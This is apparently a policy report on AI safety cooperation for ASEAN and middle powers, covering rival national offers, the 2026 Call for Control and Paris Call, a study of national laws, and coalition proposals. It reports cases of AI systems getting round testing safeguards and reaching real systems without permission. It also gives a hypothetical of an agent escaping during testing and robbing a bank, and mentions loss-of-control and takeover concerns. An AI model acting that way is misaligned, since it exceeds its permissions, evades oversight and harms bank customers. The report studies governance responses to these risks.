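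South Korea could offer more on safety. Its AI safety institute ran extra experiments in the International Network's third joint exercise, and could teach ASEAN officials to run such experiments. President Lee pledged a partnership on AI with the five Mekong countries (Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam), citing South Korea's strengths in the field, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee pledges Korea-Mekong partnership on AI, critical minerals and cross-border crime*. Those countries would benefit a good deal from training in how to test AI.

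For the bank fraud example, the most useful Korean project is an anti-scam project that South Korean police have begun with ASEANAPOL, the regional police body. It includes working-group meetings, training and visits to national anti-scam centres. The Korea Times reports that participants are also discussing a database on scam crimes. If it recorded which chatbot a gang had used, the Malaysian police and the Cambodian bank might discover, without help from an AI safety body, that they had the same problem.

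### China

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in the city and will aim to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article does not mention any power to test models or any duty to report incidents.

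Xinhua names only two ASEAN countries, Indonesia and Laos, as founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* adds Malaysia, Cambodia and Myanmar, and lists Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Timor-Leste and the Philippines as countries that did not sign. It does not mention Brunei.

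President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages 1,000 places a year across much of the world, but even twenty could make a difference to a ministry in a country like Cambodia. Their value depends largely on whether the courses teach officials to test AI systems or only to use them.

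China's offers to ASEAN as a bloc mainly concern the use of AI. It opened an AI application centre for the region in Nanning in September 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *China, ASEAN pledge to strengthen AI cooperation* (2025). The chair's statement from the foreign ministers' July meetings, published by ASEAN (2026), refers to a second AI centre and to two more institutions expected within the year, a digital economy academy and a centre for AI industry. They are meant to cover digital security, among other subjects.

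At the ASEAN–China summit on 16 November, the two sides designated 2027 as their Year of AI Cooperation. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) gives as examples of AI cooperation a bilingual system for detecting disease near the Vietnamese border and satellite monitoring of crops in Laos and Cambodia. China had also wanted the summit to adopt an "AI+" action initiative. Premier Li Qiang repeated the offer of "AI plus" cooperation, but the outcome documents Global Times lists are on other subjects.

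ASEAN governments seem to want much the same from China. A week after the summit, Vietnam's deputy foreign minister proposed cooperation on logistics, green manufacturing and agriculture, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam proposes stronger ASEAN-China cooperation in AI* (2026). Malaysia was an exception, calling at the summit for joint work with China on regulatory safeguards.

### The United States

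Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Singapore was one of seven countries that signed its non-binding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. By mid-2026 the declaration had 24 signatories. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, which relies on the US State Department's list, names the Philippines and Singapore as the only signatories from ASEAN.

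The Philippines has signed the declaration but not the framework agreement that would put it into practice. Its investment board expects to sign the agreement by the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). The plan includes a 4,000-acre industrial hub north of Manila. The government says the hub will create up to 200,000 jobs, but The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026) reports that it would displace hundreds of indigenous people and farmers and use three times the area's dry-season water supply.

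On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which extends Pax Silica to the joint protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Singapore was the only signatory from ASEAN. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the American announcement and the declaration, the signatories proposed five working groups. These would cover policy, adoption, supply chains, secure industrial sites, and the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the declaration's term for AI.

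This fifth group is the part of Pax Silica most closely related to AI safety, though the connection may be weak. The declaration is mainly about keeping hostile states away from important technology. Securing chips and data centres would not stop a chatbot that runs on them from writing fake bank messages in Khmer.

The United States has also made an offer to ASEAN as a whole. On 20 May 2026 it held the first US–ASEAN ministerial meeting on AI, which covered trusted supply chains, governance, investment and help for small businesses, according to World Trade Scanner's *US and ASEAN Launch Inaugural AI Ministerial to Deepen Regional Technology Cooperation* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, promoted it at the meeting.

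### Who has joined what

| Country | Offer | Money or other resources | Safety content | ASEAN participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Digital ministers' statement, January 2026 | No sum given | Testing, benchmarks, evaluation methods and training | ASEAN as a bloc |
| Japan | AI Safety and Security Partnership, November 2026 | None reported | Exchange of information and good practice | ASEAN as a bloc |
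| South Korea | AI Companionship Initiative, proposed November 2026 | None reported | None reported | Proposed to ASEAN as a bloc |
| China | WAICO, July 2026 | 5,000 training places, pledged separately by China | General aim of safe AI | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| China | Year of AI Cooperation, 2027 | None reported | Little; mostly applications | ASEAN as a bloc |
| United States | Pax Silica, December 2025 | Industrial hub planned in the Philippines | Supply-chain security | Philippines, Singapore |
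| United States | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | None reported | Proposed group on AI security and resilience | Singapore |

None of the four countries seems to have publicly committed a specific sum to AI safety in Southeast Asia. Canada, a smaller partner, is already funding a project with ASEAN on responsible AI governance, according to ASEAN's July statement. It is also preparing a 2027 work plan with ASEAN's senior digital officials, which may cover AI. The network's first outside money might come from a partner like Canada rather than one of the larger powers.

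### The case for joining everything

Southeast Asian governments have long tried to work with rival powers without choosing between them, and many take the same approach to AI. A country that buys its AI from abroad is safer with several suppliers, since any one of them might raise its prices or cut off access. In June, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models.

Singapore is the clearest example. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, welcomed the year of AI cooperation with China and called China "a leader in AI applications", according to CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China*. Thailand pursues the same goal differently, having joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called the same day for ASEAN countries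 to have an independent AI policy, 72news.ru reports.

The offers are also different enough to combine. Laos could send officials to a Chinese training course, help Japan develop safety tests in Lao and join the Korean anti-scam project without breaking a commitment to any of them. The Business Times concludes that ASEAN countries' decisions on WAICO reflect their own development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships more than a clear regional split. ASEAN's July statement encouraged more members to join WAICO, even though the Philippines, which chaired ASEAN at the time, had not joined.

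Japan is a large partner for ASEAN but is not one of the two AI superpowers, the United States and China. A Fulcrum commentary, summarised in VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*, argues that cooperation with Japan could therefore give ASEAN a "strategic buffer" against their rivalry, though it would not fully replace what the superpowers offer and might protect ASEAN only for a time.

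### The case that ASEAN is dividing

No ASEAN state appears to belong to both WAICO, the Chinese organisation, and Pax Silica, the American one. Five have joined WAICO, two have joined Pax Silica, and the other four have apparently joined neither. Memberships overlap only in the offers made to ASEAN as a whole, which require little of anyone.

The split also divides the two countries whose cooperation ASEAN AI Safe most needs. Malaysia, the network's host, is in WAICO, while Singapore, which has the region's most experienced testers, is in Pax Silica. Cambodia and Laos, which would benefit most from Singapore's help, are also in WAICO. Members could get used to working through these groups before the network opens. Small ministries may also have only one or two officials who handle AI, and each new partnership gives them more meetings to attend.

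A 4,000-acre hub will be harder for a government to abandon than a declaration, because it ties the government to its partner for decades. The Irish Times reports that critics in the Philippines fear Pax Silica will bind the country too closely to Washington. Links' *Pax Silica*, a left-wing critique, describes the initiative as drawing its members deeper into American technology, though it also cites Helberg's denial that the aim is to ring-fence a supply chain against China.

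The lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because WAICO was founded only in July, Pax Silica isn't binding, and neither is known to forbid its members from joining the other. Indonesia, for example, is in WAICO but also appears to have separate arrangements with American organisations, according to Mondaq. The first reading fits governments' behaviour better so far, but neither group has asked its members for anything that would make them choose between the two.

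### What would settle the question

Security terms would be the most direct evidence. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration count software, knowledge, goods and materials as sensitive technologies. If a working group decided that these included methods for testing AI models, Singapore might have to withhold those methods from Malaysia and Laos. If the group included only subjects such as chipmaking, a shared set of fraud tests in Khmer would be unaffected. The European Union has a similar worry. According to The Irish Times, it joined Pax Silica in June but is holding off on signing the new declaration until it knows that accepting an American definition of sensitive technologies would not limit its freedom to regulate.

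Southeast Asia could also face conflicting standards. Takaichi said in Manila that Japan would launch an initiative for a common Asian market in advanced technology, according to ABC Color's *Japón y la ASEAN expresan su preocupación por la "coerción económica"* (2026). Before the summit, Head Topics' *高市長官、ASEANでAI量子技術の共通市場提唱* reported that Japan planned to subsidise joint research with ASEAN, India and South Korea and turn the results into common standards, partly to reduce dependence on China. WAICO may produce standards too. Two sets would do little harm if a bank in Kuala Lumpur and one in Singapore could accept the same safety report on a chatbot. If each country's regulator rejected the other's tests, companies would have to pay for testing twice and the network would struggle to agree on a common method.

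ASEAN AI Safe could also use its first joint test to find out whether the region is divided. It could put the same fraudulent requests to one American and one Chinese chatbot, in several regional languages, and publish both sets of results. If all eleven members agreed to this, their other memberships would matter much less. If a member objected to including one country's chatbot, or to publishing its score, that would be strong evidence of division.

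## The middle-power declarations of 2026 and the national laws behind them

In late 2026, while Southeast Asian governments weighed offers from larger countries, middle powers elsewhere were asking AI companies and one another for promises on safety. They issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York in September and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. Singapore endorsed the Call for Control, but no other ASEAN state appears to have joined either declaration. Neither is binding, so much depends on what the signatories' own laws already require of AI companies, which is usually very little outside the European Union.

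### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained access to real computer systems without permission.

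They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge a model's risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

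The leaders did not choose any such thresholds, one of which might be the ability to break into a well-defended power grid without human help. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they also did not create a UN agency or a compulsory testing scheme. Governments would still have to negotiate all of these.

The leaders demand mandatory testing from companies, which is odd because a company that sets its own test can also drop it. Only a law or a regulator can make a test mandatory in the usual sense, and the leaders do not explicitly ask governments for either. This probably made the Call easier to endorse, since a government could sign it without changing its own rules.

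According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb would like the new institution to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He would prefer it to be part of the UN but wants to leave this open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped the G7, and the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027, would take up the work.

The signatories did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development that month. Støre came fairly close to doing so in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

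### Who signed it

The Finnish government's list has 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. The 20 countries are:

- **In the EU:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Iceland, Moldova and Norway.
- **In other regions:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

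Press counts differ slightly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission, perhaps because of Finland's two signatures, while enikos.gr counts all 22 leaders as countries.

Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes it as the only Asian country involved, but the article also lists Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are in Asia, and Türkiye, which is partly in Asia. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. He wanted to find practical ways to involve more countries, which Singapore could try to do as ASEAN's chair in 2027.

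The United States and China did not sign, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* notes that Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not either. The group therefore lacked the two countries that build most of the leading models and several of the middle powers with the most experience of testing them.

### The case for enforcing existing law

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, criticized the leaders' approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that people are losing control of AI companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could meanwhile carry on as before. He wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison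 and companies with fines in the billions.

This is a good argument for Brussels and Washington, which have either jurisdiction over the companies or a market the companies can't easily give up. It is less useful to Kenya or Singapore. Both have laws against hacking, but either would struggle to prosecute an executive in California, and neither has a law in force that requires developers to test their models.

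Around 400 scientists from 34 countries also found voluntary promises inadequate, but their solution was a new international organisation, which they proposed in October. It would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. An incident register would be useful even if he is right, because engineers learn from other people's failures.

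### The three commitments in the Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting followed talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Call for Control among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it. The main difference between the two calls is that AI companies also signed the Paris Call.

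The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has three main commitments.

The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository that could include test methods and results. They also recognise that the International Network of safety institutes can help make evaluation results comparable and available to more countries.

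**Responsibility.** Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will install ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

**Information sharing.** The signatories commit to reporting incidents and developing early-warning systems. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

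The public repository could be the most useful part for Southeast Asia. If the signatories build it, Cambodia's digital ministry could take a red-teaming method from it and adapt the method to Khmer without joining anything. The signatories' choice of risks to focus on is less helpful, because fake bank messages don't fit well under any of them.

### Signatories and guests

The Canadian prime minister's office named six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which reports the Canadian list, also lists ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil-society groups signed as well. All the states except France had already endorsed the Call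 for Control.

The Dutch government's page adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the signatory states, making nine, and leaves out Sakana AI. The nine are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch government may have listed participants as signatories by mistake. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), published later the same day, still lists six states and ten companies. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) describes the Japanese prime minister's speech without mentioning a signature. The list with six states is probably correct, though Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have agreed to more than the other accounts show.

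On that reading, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended without signing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD also took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had, however, agreed to voluntary safety measures in a White House accord in September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham, one of the guests, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a leading topic of the British G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, also a guest, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

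No leader of an ASEAN country attended, and no ASEAN country appears to have signed the Paris Call by early December. Southeast Asia has missed earlier negotiations too. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, none of them Southeast Asian. An ASEAN country could still sign the Paris Call, but other countries have already written the text.

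### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Paris Call as too weak. The signatories did not agree on a common limit on risk, so none of them has promised to stop developing a model at any particular level of danger. Libnanews reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. According to BetaKit, it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the United States and China.

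The wording gives the companies considerable discretion. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing arrangements. Anthropic released a model in September without first giving it to the British institute, and might be able to do so again without breaking this promise. The shutdown commitment covers only models within a developer's control, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the related danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but agree only that addressing it is important.

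No one appears to have replied to CeSIA directly in public, but the signatories' case is reasonably clear. The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Macron wrote that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety, which is a defence of voluntary action. In the Paris Call, the signatories also partly address the complaint about enforcement by committing to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.

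This answer depends on the quality of the national standards, and in a country whose authorities have set none, a company can comply strictly without doing anything.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

The best evidence on what national authorities require is an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. They stopped collecting data on 30 July, almost eight weeks before the Call for Control, so the study shows what countries had in place before making these promises.

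They recorded individual provisions instead of counting whole laws. A provision is a single rule or commitment, such as a clause requiring a company to report an accident. They took these from laws, regulators' guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and proposals for new laws, and sorted them into four areas. The example of the chatbot that writes fake bank messages shows what each area covers:

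- **Systemic risk assessment** would require the developer to consider, before release, whether the chatbot could enable fraud on a large scale.
- **Evaluation and verification** would involve testing the chatbot and checking what the developer claims about it.
- **Prohibitions** would ban certain uses or abilities and provide a way to detect breaches.
- **Serious incident reporting** would ensure that an authority heard about the fraud once it had happened.

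When the researchers looked for a provision and confirmed that a country had none, they recorded the absence as a finding. Otherwise, a blank in a table of laws could mean either that the country has no rule or that nobody checked. Local experts helped verify the results. The researchers could still have missed an obscure rule, but an absence they recorded is better evidence that no rule exists than an omission from an ordinary list of AI policies.

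Sixteen of the twenty countries have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have some in all four, but coverage is often thin. Only five have more than one provision in every area. The other six of the eleven have only one provision in at least one area, and that provision might be no more than a sentence in a national strategy.

Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. A law against fraud, for example, may well apply to a gang that uses a chatbot, but it was not written to regulate the chatbot's developer. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategies, which companies can ignore without penalty.

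The rules also tend to apply only after someone has misused an AI system. Prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do. Under a prohibition on use, a regulator can act against the gang after it has sent the messages, but has no grounds to object to a chatbot that writes them on request. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

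The 22% is a share of provisions, so a major legal duty counts the same as a minor one. The study is a working paper, and the researchers are still revising the dataset. It maps which rules exist but doesn't measure whether anyone follows them. Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the sample, so the study is a poor guide to the rest of the region. Vietnam, for example, has had a binding AI law since March 2026.

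### How the pledges compare with the laws

The 20 countries that signed the Call for Control have very different AI laws. Eight are in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate those models. Much of what these eight governments ask of companies is already law in their countries.

Norway, which helped start the Call, is in between. The AI Act was set to become Norwegian law, according to Havtil's *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, but its current status there is unclear. Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that Norway's government was still working on a new AI safety strategy three weeks after the launch.

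In other countries, the gap between what the government endorsed and its national law is wider. Singapore endorsed mandatory testing before release, but its institute tests models by agreement with companies. Kenya has a bill that would create an AI commissioner. South Africa signed five months after withdrawing its draft AI policy.

These signatures may well be sincere, because a small state can reasonably support an international rule that it cannot impose alone. Singapore, for example, would gain little from a testing law if companies responded by releasing their models there last.

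But this explanation is incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before they agree on which AI abilities to ban. Incident reporting is a good example, because requiring a company to tell the authorities about a serious accident is much less likely to drive it away than requiring it to hand over an unreleased model. Leicht is more sceptical and doubts that middle powers' laws can do much to constrain frontier developers.

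Incident reporting is also becoming more urgent. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Some of the increase may reflect greater press attention.

### Following one alert through France and Canada

The Paris signatories want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which people lose control of an AI system. France and Canada are useful examples of how this would work. Schwab and colleagues treat both as borderline middle powers, and their study covers the EU law that applies in France.

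Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and breaks into a bank with customers in Paris and Toronto. It copies account details and moves some money before the company notices and shuts it down.

In France, the main law is the EU's AI Act. If the agent runs on a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice normally allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers an agent that escapes during testing, so the developer might argue that it doesn't have to report the escape. EU financial law separately requires the bank to report major computer incidents to its supervisor.

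The French government could therefore learn of the break-in from the bank before it learned about the agent. The developer's report would go first to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission did not sign the Paris Call. ABC Color lists the UN and the OECD among the attendees, but no EU representative. France has promised to share alerts, but it may receive them only second-hand, and EU confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can pass on.

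Canada does not appear to have a comparable law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The bank would still report the attack to the federal banking supervisor, which expects to hear about serious technology incidents within 24 hours. If the stolen data created a real risk of significant harm, the bank would also have to inform the Privacy Commissioner. But the bank might not know that the attacker was an AI agent, in which case it could not tell either agency.

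This fits a pattern Schwab and colleagues found across their sample. Reporting duties usually come from older rules on other subjects and fall on the businesses those rules already covered, such as banks, not on the company that built the model. Four in five of the public bodies the researchers mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

The developer could tell the Canadian AI Safety Institute what had happened, but no Canadian law seems to require it. If the developer were OpenAI, for example, Canada could remind it that it publicly agreed to the principle of sharing such information in the Paris Call. Google has not agreed to it, so Canada would have no such commitment to cite.

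| | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Law covering the developer's report | EU AI Act, if it applies during testing | None known |
| Who receives the developer's report | AI Office in Brussels | Possibly the AI safety institute, voluntarily |
| Who receives the bank's report | Financial supervisor | Banking supervisor, and the Privacy Commissioner if the data breach is serious enough |
| If the developer is OpenAI | AI Act and Paris Call | Paris Call only |
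| If the developer is Google | AI Act only | Neither |

The last step is getting the alert from one country to the other. Suppose the developer reports to the AI Office on Tuesday while investigators in Toronto are still looking for a human hacker. The Paris signatories have not named an office to connect the two. They committed in general terms to early-warning systems, but in the detailed text they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies might pass on the alert through their existing contacts, but they would first need to know that an AI agent was involved.

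The alert system therefore fails the five-part test for operational practice. It has no known responsible body, staff, budget or written procedure, and no record of use. This is not surprising, since the system was less than a month old in early December. The signatories could sensibly start by each naming one office to receive alerts and all adopting the same short form and deadline.

If the bank also had a branch in Kuala Lumpur, the Malaysian authorities would be in a weaker position than Canada's. Malaysia has not signed the Paris Call, and a Malaysian duty to report AI incidents is only a proposal for a bill. Malaysia could ask the signatories to include it in their alerts. ASEAN AI Safe could make the same request for all eleven members once it has an office to receive the alerts.

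## Proposals for a middle-power coalition

Companies and governments face no penalty for breaking the promises in the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Several researchers and campaigners want middle powers to form a bloc that could impose penalties, or at least bargain harder. No such bloc appears to exist yet. The proposals range from buying hospital systems together to sanctioning any country that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

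### Carney's speech and the Ottawa meeting

Much of the recent interest stems from a speech by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, at Davos in January 2026. He argued that democratic middle powers could work together against the breakdown of the world order. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and why this has become a global necessity*, notes that the speech did not explain how. In March, Carney told the Australian parliament that different groups of willing countries could take up different subjects, and gave AI and digital policy as one of five examples.

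The subject became more urgent on 12 June, when the United States issued an order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the country had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. The United States later lifted the controls, but Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) describes what remained as essentially a licensing regime for frontier models.

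A few days after the order, policy advisers and campaigners met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that they wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. The meeting's rules kept most speakers anonymous. One adviser admitted that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and thought a coalition was needed to change that. Another had found on a trip to California that some employees of leading AI companies wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust the American government. That same week, Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

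### An agreement to deter superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, designed the most drastic plan. They worry that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else permanently, or lose control of it and cause human extinction. A middle power cannot win the race to build superintelligence. It can ally with a superpower and hope the winner respects its independence, but this would not help if the superpower lost control of its AI.

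One proposal is a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a government could show that it was willing to act, without having to confront either country almost alone.

Without the United States, the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would easily meet the economic threshold but not the population threshold. By Emerson's country figures, they have about 1.1 billion people, roughly 13% of the world's population. To reach the population threshold, they would need India or several other large developing countries to join them. Adding the eleven ASEAN states, with 700 million people, would be just enough.

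Members would then put pressure on outsiders in stages:

- **Trade restrictions** would limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, as well as imports of AI services from them.
- **Penalties** would grow with the danger of an outsider's research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Self-defence** would be the last resort. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack.

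Members would agree in advance on red lines and the penalty for crossing each one, and would impose the penalties together. An outsider would know what to expect and would find it harder to retaliate against one member at a time.

To check compliance, they would use a scheme such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, so the treaty would limit training and track the chips. It would also restrict research that could advance frontier AI or undermine the checks. Governments would start with transparency measures and build up to the full scheme. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists procedures for settling disputes and leaving the treaty, and allows for narrow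 military or cyber operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the question of whether states would accept the monitoring that such a ban requires. The problem is worse for a coalition of middle powers, because the countries most likely to build superintelligence would start outside it. Canada could let inspectors into its data centres, but that would reveal nothing about a data centre in Texas. Members would have to rely on intelligence and their export records.

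Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to change American AI development, but argues that those requirements make it politically impossible. The plan offers a country no way back once it has committed, and each member could gain a great deal by defecting. For example, a South Korean government would find it hard to refuse if Washington offered a trade deal and guaranteed access to AI in return for leaving.

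The designers answer that membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, since outsiders would lose more trade, and that each superpower could hurt the other by joining. MIRI argues more generally that a ban can work without every country if the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing. This argument better supports a coalition that includes the United States, because middle powers control only parts of that supply chain.

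In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to defect. But a government that doubts the danger would mostly see the plan's drawbacks, and the plan gets harder to carry out if governments wait for proof. The plan's designers concede that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought it was close to winning.

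### Conditions on market access

A milder approach is to let companies sell AI in members' countries only on terms the members set together. The EU already sets such terms on its own through its AI Act. Leicht acknowledges that when a market is vital to a company, conditions for selling there can end up governing how it develops its models. Companies would lose more by abandoning a larger group of countries. Emerson points out that the EU and the twelve members of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, account for 30% of world trade and more than half of American trade. They have been discussing trade rules, not AI safety, but Emerson thinks that even talking about joint retaliation could restrain the US or China.

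*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought also published, focuses more on getting access to AI than on restricting it. It recommends that middle powers insist on buying frontier AI on equal commercial terms and be ready, if the United States refuses, to stop sending it AI chips and turn to China. It also recommends that they later use their leverage to make sure that any superintelligence would refuse to help either superpower disempower them. Checking this would require far deeper access to a model than Britain's institute gets for its tests.

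Countries could also pool their positions in the chip supply chain. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* suggests combining the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, South Korea's memory chips, Japan's semiconductor equipment and energy from Canada and Norway. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet this has given Europe almost no bargaining power. Because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade, ASML has mainly attracted American pressure. guywj correctly replies that nobody has tried using all these positions together, but the United States could still offer each member a separate deal.

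Brookings advises against using these supplies as threats at all, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Chatham House suggests that a bloc appeal to the companies' interests, since they need customers' trust and don't want to cause a widespread cyber crisis. This approach is less risky, but companies can refuse more easily.

Chinese models are harder to keep out of a market than American ones. The day after Washington's June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and run. A regulator could tell banks not to use the model, but could hardly stop a gang in another country from using it.

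### Building a frontier model together

Some proposals would have middle powers build a leading model of their own. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which appeared on the OECD's AI website but gives only its authors' views, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training is expensive but happens once, so countries could share the cost and each run the model on their own computers. They could also train it across several countries without moving sensitive data abroad.

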